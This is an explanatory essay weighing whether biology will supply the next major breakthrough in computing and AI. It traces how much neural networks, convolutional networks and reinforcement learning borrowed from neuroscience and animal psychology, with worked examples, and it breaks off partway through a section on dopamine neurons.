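# Will biology supply the next major breakthrough in computing and AI? The record of ideas borrowed between fields

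## What would it mean for a breakthrough to come from biology?

Computer scientists have taken ideas from many other disciplines, including logic, physics, statistics and biology. Two of their best-known methods have biological names. A neural network is a program made of simple units, loosely resembling nerve cells, joined by adjustable weights. People train it on examples instead of programming it by hand. Neural networks now underlie almost all of artificial intelligence (AI). A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and selects, recombines and mutates them, roughly as evolution does with organisms. Many researchers and some of their funders conclude that because computing got these two ideas from biology, its next big idea will probably come from there too.

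The argument dates back to at least 2007, when Tempesti, in *Biological Inspiration in the Design of Computing Systems*, placed biological inspiration "at the very heart of all computing machines" and asked whether it could help define the next generation of them. Nima Dehghani credits brains with inspiring neural networks and evolution with inspiring genetic algorithms, and wants AI researchers to draw their next abstractions from a wider range of biology. The boldest recent statement comes from NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI, especially to improve AI by studying brains. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Their paper grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop with about seventy participants.

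Funders have acted on the forecast that biology will supply the next breakthrough. *Nature Computes Better* (Bramhavar, 2023), written for the British research agency ARIA, described computing on principles found in nature as an area "likely to yield breakthroughs". When ARIA reorganised its portfolio in August 2026, it wrote that the beliefs behind the document still hold. Those beliefs cover more than biology, since one of the four concerns statistical physics. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to map real neurons and look for what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm". According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), the company has not yet shown a working system that matches its ambitions.

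The argument contains three claims:

1. Past breakthroughs in computing came from biology often enough to form a pattern.
2. Living things still embody useful principles that engineers do not yet have.
3. The sources of a field's past breakthroughs are a good guide to the source of its next one.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. The neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their actual machinery, which counts against the claim about the record. But he also thinks the brain has an efficiency and flexibility that artificial systems have yet to match, so he can still expect useful principles to come from the brain.

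The forecast depends on the claim about predictability, which usually gets the least argument. Zador and colleagues base their forecast on the observation that none of AI's major architectures emerged from scaling up its predecessor and that neuroscience informed most of them, which is an induction from a handful of cases. People have also made this forecast before. In *What is the future of intelligence?*, a Google researcher recalls that in the 2010s he expected thinking machines to require a new scientific insight, probably one inspired by neuroscience. He says that view was well within the mainstream at the time, and he has since abandoned it.

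To keep its claims testable, this report defines a breakthrough as an idea or method that a large part of later work in the field depends on, so nobody can identify one until that work exists. The source field is the discipline in which the idea was developed before it was used in computing or AI. Neither the inventor's training nor the metaphor the inventor later used to explain the method determines the source field.

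### Four grades of borrowing

How many computing advances came from biology depends on how loosely one reads "inspired by biology." The National Research Council's *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005) dismisses as absurd the idea that computing can progress only through biology. A more reasonable reading counts cases in which people derived a principle by studying an organism and then applied it to a computing problem. The report uses a broader definition, which also includes principles that originated outside biology but are easier to see in a living system. That definition suits a survey of possible research, but it is too broad for a forecast about where ideas will come from, because it gives a biological illustration as much weight as a biological discovery. Even so, the report found "only a few examples" of successful computing innovations with a biological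 inspiration.

A better approach is to ask how much people took. The committee's own examples sort into four grades.

At the low end, biology supplies only motivation. An organism proves that something is possible, and engineers find their own way to do it. Birds showed that flight was possible, but as the committee put it, "a study of birds did not lead to the airplane". Such a proof can still be very useful. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project thought that the most valuable information the Soviet bomb programme obtained was the public fact that a nuclear explosion was possible.

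A loose analogy borrows a way of thinking but not a specific mechanism. Security experts who call a market dominated by one operating system a "monoculture" are borrowing from ecology, where a uniform population is highly vulnerable to outside threats. The comparison is useful, but it does not establish how much diversity a computer network needs or what kind.

Engineers who borrow a specific mechanism copy how the organism does the job. Some robot builders, for example, replace gears with polymers that change shape under a voltage, imitating how muscles work. Engineers sometimes use the biological material itself, as in the committee's example of a silk moth wired to instruments to serve as a chemical sensor.

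The grades matter for the forecast because they indicate what a future breakthrough would need from biologists. If the typical case is motivation only, engineers already have what they need, because knowing that brains exist is enough. New laboratory work on brains or cells becomes a likely route to new computing only if the typical case is a specific mechanism. The famous cases are hard to grade. For example, the committee listed neural networks among the borrowed mechanisms but warned that their resemblance to real neural systems "may be tenuous".

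In convergence, engineers and biologists arrive at the same mechanism separately, without borrowing, and somebody notices the likeness afterwards. Zador and colleagues supply an example. They list the discovery that certain dopamine neurons signal the gap between expected and received reward, and add that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had "independently formalized the same signal" in a learning method. A few lines later they describe every case on their list as an insight "extracted from a specific neuroscience finding", which cannot be true of this one if the work was independent. Convergence lends some support to the claim that organisms contain good mechanisms, but it counts against the claim about the record, because the engineers found the mechanism without the biology.

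Real borrowing can also make little difference. The counterfactual test is whether the method would have appeared at about the same time without the source field. This can only be judged indirectly, from who else was already working towards the method and whether the inventors used a particular finding or only a vocabulary. Writing in Communications of the ACM, the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley apply this reasoning to the popular belief that the modern computer came out of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. They point out that groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania had started building computers without knowing of the paper, and they find no important feature of the standard design that could have come only from it.

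### What an artificial neuron computes

To judge how much a neural network owes to the brain, one has to know what its units do. An artificial neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant (the "bias") and y is the output. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, with weights 0.8 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the neuron outputs 0.7. If x₂ rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.3 and the output is zero. Without this nonlinear step, a stack of such units of any depth would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

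Training means changing the weights and biases so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. Suppose the right answer for the original inputs was 1. The output of 0.7 is too low, so all three adjustable numbers should go up. The weight on x₁ should go up more than the weight on x₂, because x₁ is twice as large and a change in its weight has twice the effect. One small training step might move the weights to 0.86 and −0.37 and the bias to 0.16, which raises the output to 0.835. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. What the network has learned is stored in its weights.

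The transformer, the 2017 network design used in large language models, scores how strongly each word in a passage relates to every other word and uses those scores to determine what information to combine. A genetic algorithm searches by selection, which does not require such a network. It scores many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats.

The transformer also shows that a biological-sounding name is weak evidence of a biological origin. Engineers call its scoring step "attention", and Zador and colleagues connect it to the way the cortex allocates processing to relevant inputs. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* disputes the connection because the step rates the relationship between pairs of words, whereas attention in neuroscience adjusts processing according to expectations or deliberate control. The step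 also multiplies two sets of activity values, which is awkward for real neurons to do.

### McCulloch, Pitts and the EDVAC report

Nearly every history of brain-inspired computing begins with *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. Historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark, as Abraham observes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*. McCulloch and Pitts reduced the physiology of their day to five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions where other neurons reach it, are active within a short period. The only delay that matters is at the synapses. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the network never changes.

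Given these assumptions, the firing of a neuron at a given moment behaves like a statement that is either true or false. A neuron that needs both of its two inputs computes "and"; one that needs only one of them computes "or"; one with an exciting and an inhibiting input computes "this and not that". McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas can describe any network without loops, and that for any formula of a suitable kind one can construct a network that behaves accordingly. They applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. They wrote this as two logical conditions and designed a small network that satisfies them. They also remarked that a network equipped with a tape could compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the imaginary device Turing had used to define computability.

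McCulloch and Pitts took the threshold and the all-or-none impulse from physiology. The rest of their model is logic, and their paper cites only three books, all on logic, by Carnap, Hilbert and Ackermann, and Whitehead and Russell (*Principia Mathematica*). They knew the model left out a lot. They held that learning makes lasting changes to a real nervous system, and although they showed that a fixed network with loops could formally stand in for a changing one, they warned that they did not regard this equivalence as "a factual explanation". Modern AI depends on training, which alters the connections in a network, and their fifth assumption forbids that. Networks that learned their weights from data arrived only with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958. Artificial neural networks still use the simplified unit, and the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls these networks "huge simplifications"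 in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

The paper is also said to have led to the digital computer. In June 1945, colleagues of the mathematician John von Neumann circulated his "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", a plan for the successor to ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. The plan stored programs and data together, as numbers, in one large rewritable memory, and it became the model for the first generation of modern computers. The 49-page report contains a single citation, to McCulloch and Pitts.

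Writers draw opposite lessons from that citation. Anthony Zador, in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, sees it as an early exchange of ideas that laid the groundwork for decades of mutual inspiration. The essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" opens with the same fact but argues that computer science and neuroscience soon diverged.

The archival evidence favours a modest reading of biology's role. Von Neumann took the parallel with the brain seriously. He called the machine's major components "organs" and drew its circuits in a notation based on idealised neurons, and in a set of lectures from later in 1945 he gave networks of neurons more than twice the space he gave Turing machines. But the notation could describe circuits that engineers had already designed. Haigh and Priestley found that an adding circuit in those lectures, drawn as neurons, closely resembles a sketch that von Neumann's colleague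 Herman Goldstine had sent him in May. The sketch showed an adder that ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were then patenting. Calvin Mooers, who worked on a computer for the US Navy, recalled that his team was not ready for a discussion in terms of neurons and would have coped better with the language of electronics.

The counterfactual test gives the same result. Claude Shannon had already shown that digital circuits and logical propositions are equivalent, which is the part of McCulloch and Pitts's work that a circuit designer could use. Several groups were already building computers, and it is hard to see what they would have needed from a theory of neurons. The best argument for an influence is that idealised neurons helped von Neumann set aside the details of vacuum tubes and think about the machine as a whole. Arthur Burks, who worked on ENIAC, thought this abstraction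 was von Neumann's crucial contribution. But Shannon's logic could have served the same purpose, so biology seems to have supplied only a loose analogy, and probably one that von Neumann could have done without. In any case, the resulting design is unlike the brain, because it moves data between a memory and a separate processor, whereas the brain stores and processes information in the same place. Removing that separation is one of the things Flourish's backers are now paying for.

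## How much did neural networks take from the brain?

McCulloch and Pitts's networks had fixed connections, so someone had to design them for each task. In *The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt proposed a network that would adjust its own connections through experience. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to explain how brains store memories. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he complained that people kept mistaking his work for engineering, and wrote that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

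A simple perceptron has a "retina" of light-sensitive points, a layer of association units wired to those points at random, and a response unit that gives the answer. Each association unit is a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, except that an inhibiting input counts against the exciting ones instead of blocking them. Only the connections from the association units to the response unit change with experience.

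Animal experiments played a small part in this design. Rosenblatt wanted to account for the findings of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had concluded from studies of brain-damaged animals that memories are spread across the cortex. He drew on the theorists Donald Hebb and Friedrich Hayek for the idea that activity changes the connections between cells, but found their theories suggestive but too inexact to show whether such a system would work.

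Rosenblatt's learning rule changed between 1958 and 1962. In 1958, a unit's output became more effective the more the unit was active. In one version, cells competed for "metabolic materials", so active cells gained at the expense of inactive ones. By 1962 he had an error-correcting procedure, which adjusts the weights only when the answer is wrong. Suppose two association units are active, with weights of 0.2 and −0.5. The sum is −0.3, so the perceptron outputs −1. If the right answer is +1, the procedure adds, say, 0.2 to both weights. They become 0.4 and −0.3, which sum to 0.1, so the output is now correct. Weights from inactive units stay the same.

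Modern training descends from this second rule, which is less biological than the first. It needs a source outside the network to supply the right answer, and Rosenblatt did not derive the rule from recordings of neurons. It appealed mainly because he could prove that it finds working weights whenever they exist.

The simple perceptron also had a weakness that influenced later work. If it learned to recognise a square on the left of its retina, it could not recognise the same square on the right, because the image there fell on none of the same points.

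### What Hubel and Wiesel measured, and what Fukushima added

In the late 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. At first they used round spots of light and got no response. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, their breakthrough came in 1958, when they inserted a slide with a black dot into the instrument and a cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the moving slide.

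In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. They moved a small light around and marked where it raised or lowered a cell's firing, an area called the cell's receptive field. Many fields had a long, narrow strip where light raised firing, with regions on either side where it lowered firing, or the reverse. The response to a bar of light therefore depended heavily on the bar's angle. One cell fired strongly at a vertical bar but did not respond to a horizontal one.

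Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described a larger sample of 303 cells. They classified 233 as "simple", meaning that a map made with small spots roughly predicted their responses. The other 70 were "complex". A complex cell also preferred lines at a particular angle, but it responded to them anywhere within a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, so a line at that angle anywhere in the area would set off at least one of them. They had not traced this wiring, and they called the scheme "obviously tentative". They also speculated that a further stage of the same kind could let an animal recognise a shape wherever it appeared, a task the simple perceptron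 had failed at.

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had the same trouble with a network he published in 1975, which treated a pattern in a new position as a new pattern. He solved the problem in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) by turning Hubel and Wiesel's tentative scheme into a working program. The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect features as simple cells do, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells responds strongly. Fukushima repeated this pair of layers several times, well beyond the stages Hubel and Wiesel had described. Each stage tolerates a slightly larger shift in the pattern's position, until the final cells respond to a shape in any position.

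For this to work, Fukushima needed the same feature detector at every position. He therefore arranged the S-cells in sheets and gave all the cells in a sheet the same input connections, shifted to match each cell's position. During training, the program picked the most responsive cell in a sheet, strengthened its input connections, and copied the change to all the other cells in the sheet.

He admitted that this was an assumption, and wrote that it was "not known" whether real synapses develop in this way, or by what mechanism they could. His best support was that nerve fibres from the eye of a fish or amphibian form an orderly map when they grow back after damage. But this shows only that neighbouring fibres keep their order, and gives no reason to think that distant cells end up with identical connections.

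### A revival that set out to explain the mind

David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton brought neural networks back to prominence in the 1980s. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid them to model human thought. "I was never thinking about building an AI," McClelland said in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024).

McClelland and Rumelhart began with how people read. People recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string, and they can often guess a partly hidden word. Most theorists of language at the time thought the mind manipulated symbols according to rules. But McClelland had a background in sensory physiology, and recordings from single cells in cat cortex had helped persuade him that perception is gradual and sensitive to context. He and Rumelhart built a network in which units for letters and words influenced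 one another, and its results resembled those of human volunteers.

When Hinton joined Rumelhart and McClelland, he proposed that a word or idea should correspond to a pattern of activity across many units rather than to a single unit. He also suggested that Rumelhart make reducing the network's error an explicit goal and derive a procedure for doing so. The result was backpropagation, which other researchers also developed at about the same time. McClelland says nobody ever thought it accurately described how the brain works.

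Neural networks are a better precedent for funding brain research for the sake of AI than they first appear. People who wanted to understand the mind kept working on them while most AI researchers were writing rules for symbols, and neither these people nor their funders expected the commercial result. But they took only motivation and a loose analogy from neuroscience, which gave them a reason to believe in large numbers of simple units working in parallel. They got their training method by treating learning as a problem of minimising error.

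### How 802,816 weights became 25

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filter at every position of an image. The first practical one came from AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained it to read handwritten zip codes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York. It rejected about 9% of the handwritten digits as too uncertain and misread 1% of those it accepted.

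The main difficulty was the number of weights. A network with too many can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, and the group had fewer than 10,000 training images. Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a single output map of 28 by 28 units, which is the number of positions that a 5 by 5 filter can occupy without crossing the edge. Leaving out the biases, there are three ways to connect them:

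| Arrangement | Weights to learn | Basis in the visual system |
|---|---|---|
| Every output unit connects to every pixel | 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 | None |
| Each output unit connects to its own 5 by 5 patch | 784 × 25 = 19,600 | Cells respond to small parts of the visual field |
| All output units use the same 5 by 5 filter | 25 | Similar detectors recur across the field, but not exact copies |

Local connection reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 41. Sharing reduces it by a further factor of 784. In symbols, the output at row i and column j is

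y(i, j) = f(Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) + b)

where the sum runs over the 25 positions (u, v) in the filter. The weight w depends on the position within the filter but not on i or j, so every output unit uses the same 25 numbers. Mathematicians and engineers call this operation a convolution.

The first layer of the Bell Labs network had four such maps of 576 units each. Because all the units in a map shared one filter and one bias, the layer needed only 104 adjustable numbers. It would have needed 59,904 if each unit had its own filter and bias. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights.

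Le Cun and colleagues gave engineering reasons for all this. They used local connections because combining local features was a well-known way to recognise shapes, and shared weights because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in another. They credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams. The abstract of a companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), likewise attributes the network's constraints to "the task domain". They called the alternation of feature detection with averaging "reminiscent" of the neocognitron, but cited no physiology.

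### Gershman's case against the usual story

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues that convolutional networks contradicted the biological evidence from the start. A shared filter requires every cell in a map to have the same receptive field, apart from its position. Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied much more than this. Some had lopsided fields, the fields ranged in width from about 4 to 10 degrees, and some cells responded to only one eye while others responded to both. Gershman points out that the assumption of uniform fields, though biologically doubtful, proved so useful because it allows the weights to be shared.

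Some of this evidence is weaker than Gershman suggests. A convolutional layer usually has many maps, each with its own filter, so a cortex that worked the same way would also contain a mixture of cell types. In their 1962 paper Hubel and Wiesel even described each small region of the visual field as "represented over and over again", for one angle after another. Differences between cells count against shared filters only if they depend on which part of the visual field a cell responds to. Gershman does have evidence of that kind, since receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, as Hubel and Wiesel had already noted in 1962. So the cortex repeats its detectors, but not exactly, and Gershman's conclusion holds.

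Gershman also argues more generally that nobody can read a computational principle straight off biological data. A recording contains so much detail that a researcher needs a theory to know which details matter. In neuroscience, those theories have often come from other fields. For example, information theory led to models of how neurons encode signals efficiently, and statistical mechanics led to models of memory. Gershman thinks the word "inspiration" risks meaning nothing if it only refers to loose borrowing, while borrowing the right details requires already having a computational theory to identify them.

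Fukushima's choices fit this description. He kept the preference for particular features and the tolerance of movement but dropped the differences between the eyes, and the recordings alone gave him no reason to choose that way. But Hubel and Wiesel's work is harder to reconcile with Gershman's view. They had no theory that predicted cells tuned to angles, and found them by accident. Then, as physiologists trying to make sense of their own data, they proposed a computational principle, that a cell could tolerate movement by pooling the signals of less tolerant cells.

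Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". Convolutional networks did become important models of the visual cortex, which supports him. His longer list of ideas imported into neuroscience is weaker evidence, because information theory and statistical mechanics did not come from AI, and because neuroscience can import many ideas and still export a few important ones.

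### The reply from neuroscience

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), written at the AI company DeepMind seven years before Gershman's paper. It argues that it makes sense to study the brain because the space of possible designs is enormous, probably few of them work, and the brain is the only existing proof that human-level intelligence is possible. The paper is concerned with the brain's algorithms and overall architecture, and much less with how its cells carry them out. On that view, it hardly matters that real receptive fields vary in size, because engineers were never supposed to copy such details.

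This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about shared filters, but it makes the historical claim much easier to satisfy. Hassabis and colleagues also define neuroscience "in the widest possible sense", which includes psychology. By that definition, Rosenblatt and the 1980s group were both doing neuroscience, and backpropagation can count as a success for the field even though its inventors did not find it in a brain. Funders would be wrong to read the paper as an argument for recording from more neurons.

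Zador and colleagues defend a stronger claim, that each of the advances on their list came from a specific finding in neuroscience. Convolutional networks are probably the best case for it, but even there the finding supplied only part of the design. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings revealed how cells in the visual cortex filter their inputs. The pooling was their hypothesis about what they had recorded, although Hassabis and colleagues write that recordings "revealed" both.

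Claims about smaller techniques need similar care. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units for each training example, which helps the network to generalise. Hassabis and colleagues say that the randomness of real neurons motivated the technique. That may be true, but noisy firing alone does not imply that switching units off during training will improve a network's performance afterwards. Gershman observes that neuroscientists' theories of what neural noise is for, including the theory that it helps with generalisation, typically start from engineering ideas.

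Rectified units, which turn negative sums into zero, have a better claim to a biological origin. Fukushima used this function in 1980 for a physiological reason: the outputs represented neurons' firing rates, which cannot be negative. The Bell Labs network used a smooth squashing function instead. Rectified units became standard only in the 2010s, when engineers adopted them because they made deep networks easier to train.

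### Would convolutional networks have appeared anyway?

The counterfactual test gives a different result for each part of the design. Local connections do not depend on Hubel and Wiesel's work. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace them to the perceptron, which they describe as almost simultaneous with that work. Rosenblatt had them slightly earlier. A fuller version of his 1958 perceptron had a layer of units that drew most of their inputs from neighbouring points on the retina. But he added that physiological evidence seemed to support this arrangement, so removing the cat experiments does not remove biology's influence entirely.

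Engineers could easily have arrived at shared filters without studying the brain. They were already using convolution to process signals, and they didn't need to know anything about animals to see that a useful detector should work anywhere in an image. Anyone with a few thousand training images and a network too large for them would have had a strong reason to try sharing filters.

The alternation of detecting and pooling is the idea most likely to have been borrowed from the brain. Fukushima's program took it from Hubel and Wiesel's hypothesis, and Le Cun's group knew the program when they built their own. Among the grades of borrowing, this counts as a specific mechanism, although a simplified one. Engineers might still have found it without Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats, because lowering the resolution of an image is an ordinary way to make small shifts matter less. It seems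 plausible that this would have taken some years longer, but not decades.

It is also uncertain how much a delay would have mattered at first. At the same time as the Bell Labs work, Martin and Pittman trained networks on handprinted digits and letters and found that, given a large training set, the layout of the connections had "surprisingly little effect" on how well the networks generalised. Their networks reached error rates of 1–2% when rejecting a tenth of the characters. The characters came from bank checks and stylus input, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the zip codes. Still, the results suggest that for reading characters in 1989, a large training set could provide much of the benefit of a good design.

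## How much did reinforcement learning take from animals?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, as an animal does when it looks for food. The program receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing but don't indicate what it should have done instead. By contrast, to train a network to read zip codes, people have to supply the right answer for every image.

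Psychologists studied this kind of learning long before computer scientists did. In 1911 Edward Thorndike, who experimented on cats, proposed the "law of effect": an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied how animals learn to predict. He sounded a metronome shortly before feeding a dog, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound alone.

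Animals do not always link two events that often occur close together. In 1968 Leon Kamin reported one exception, which psychologists call blocking. Suppose a rabbit has learned to close its inner eyelid at a tone because a puff of air to the eye always follows. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and keeps delivering the puffs. When the rabbit later sees the light alone, it barely responds, although a puff had followed the light every time.

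In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule by which animals learn only when something surprises them:

ΔV = α(R − V_total)

Here V is how strongly one signal, such as the tone, predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after a trial. R is the size of the outcome, V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, and α sets the speed of learning. If R is 1 and the tone already has a strength of 1, the error on the first trial with the light is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, a review of the evidence, called the model the most influential theory of associative learning from animal research in 25 years.

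The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published essentially the same rule in 1960 as a way to train adaptive circuits. Sutton and Barto seem to have been the first to point out the match, in 1981, so the two fields appear to have arrived at the rule independently.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot handle a reward that arrives after a chain of events. Pavlov described such a chain. Once a dog had learned to salivate at the metronome, his assistant repeatedly showed it a black square, then sounded the metronome, and gave no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. The rule instead predicts that the square should become a sign that food is not coming, because R is 0 without food and the metronome makes V_total 1, so the error is −1. Similarly, a checkers program gets a win or a loss only after dozens of moves, and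 must determine which of them deserve the credit.

### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the one that follows it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

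In reinforcement learning, the program usually predicts the total reward still to come, which is called the value of its current state. Whenever it moves from a state s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r, it makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program moves its old estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), which is based on more information because it includes one step of what really happened.

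Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B leads to a reward of 1 that ends the trial. The learning rate α is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the values of both states start at 0.

| Trial | Error on moving from A to B | New value of A | Error when the reward arrives | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

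On the first trial A gains nothing, because B is still worth 0 when the program reaches it. On the second, B is worth 0.5, so A rises halfway to that value, to 0.25. With more trials both values approach 1, even though no reward ever directly follows A, just as no food ever followed the black square.

Sutton uses a board game to show why it can make sense to learn from a guess even when the real outcome will soon be known. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a familiar one that loses 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. A method that learns only from final outcomes would rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one, while a temporal-difference method would rate it as bad, which is more sensible because the win was probably luck.

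The program can also keep a fading record of the states it has recently visited, and give a state k steps back a share λᵏ of each update, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the first reward in the example immediately raises A to 0.25.

### Two routes to the same method

Animals did influence the people who developed this method. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that in the late 1970s he joined a project to assess a hypothesis by Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force. Klopf thought each neuron was a hedonist that adjusts its connections to increase a local equivalent of pleasure and reduce a local equivalent of pain. Sutton joined the project as a graduate student. The fading record of recent states goes back to similar conjectures about synapses, although nobody had observed such a record in synapses at the time.

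The group's first surprise was that AI researchers had mostly stopped studying trial and error, often without noticing. Rosenblatt and Widrow had used the language of reward and punishment, but their systems needed someone to supply the correct output. Barto compares a reward to the verdict of a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one.

The other route did not involve animals. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of finding the best sequence of decisions. For a fixed way of acting, his central equation is

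V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where E means the average over everything that might happen next. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the two sides of this equation, measured on a single experience instead of an average. Bellman's methods need a complete description of the problem, including the probability of every possible result. A temporal-difference method needs only experience.

In 1959 Arthur Samuel published a checkers program that adjusted its score for each position to match the score of a later one. He did not mention animal learning, and apparently got the idea from Claude Shannon's suggestion about chess. Barto has found no sign that Samuel and Bellman knew of each other's work. In 1977 Ian Witten published the simplest form of the temporal-difference rule, for an adaptive controller. Sutton and Barto came across his paper only in 1981.

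In 1989 Chris Watkins fully combined learning from experience with dynamic programming in a method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. By then it had become natural to describe reinforcement learning in engineering terms. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented it to a conference of control engineers as a "direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems".

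Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program showed the practical advantage. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that conventional dynamic programming would have taken more than 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the day. Tesauro's program learned to play nearly as well as the world's best players by playing a million or more games against itself.

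### Did the animals or the engineering come first?

Sutton and Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981. Sutton published a general account of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and in 1990 he and Barto used it to build a better model of conditioning. Gershman, who doubts that anyone can read computational principles off biological data, notes that the 1981 and 1990 papers rely on largely the same experiments. He argues that if those experiments had strongly inspired the algorithm, Sutton and Barto should have had it in 1981. They spent the intervening years working out the structure of the engineering problem, and only then could they explain the animals' behavior properly. He concludes that animal learning inspired the algorithm only in a fairly weak sense.

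The dates support him less than he suggests, because the 1981 model already contained an early form of the idea. It learned from changes between successive predictions, and Sutton himself lists it among the earlier uses of temporal differences. It also made a new prediction about animals: blocking should fail if the added signal starts before the familiar one. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987. The general theory, which Sutton and Barto still lacked in 1981, did come from engineering and mathematics. It includes a proof that the method settles on the right answers and an explanation of how it relates to dynamic programming.

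There is also a good case that the problem came from the study of animal learning. Psychologists had long known that a signal which predicts food can itself act as a reward, as the metronome did for Pavlov's dog. Temporal-difference learning turns this into a procedure in which a rise in predicted reward changes the program's estimates as a reward would. Sutton developed his early rules from Klopf's ideas and theories of animal learning, and he and Barto recognised the connection to Samuel only afterwards. They seem to have borrowed something closer to a specific mechanism than to a loose analogy, though psychologists had inferred that mechanism from behaviour, without recording from neurons.

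The method would almost certainly have existed without Sutton and Barto's reading in psychology, since Samuel had a version in 1959 and Witten had another in 1977. But almost nobody built on Samuel's version for about twenty years. The animal experiments may have mattered most by persuading a few people that learning from reward was a separate problem and worth devoting a career to.

### Dopamine

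The best-known link between reinforcement learning and the brain came later. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in reward. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected reward. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the cells fired at the cue and hardly responded to the reward. If the expected reward did not arrive, their firing dropped.

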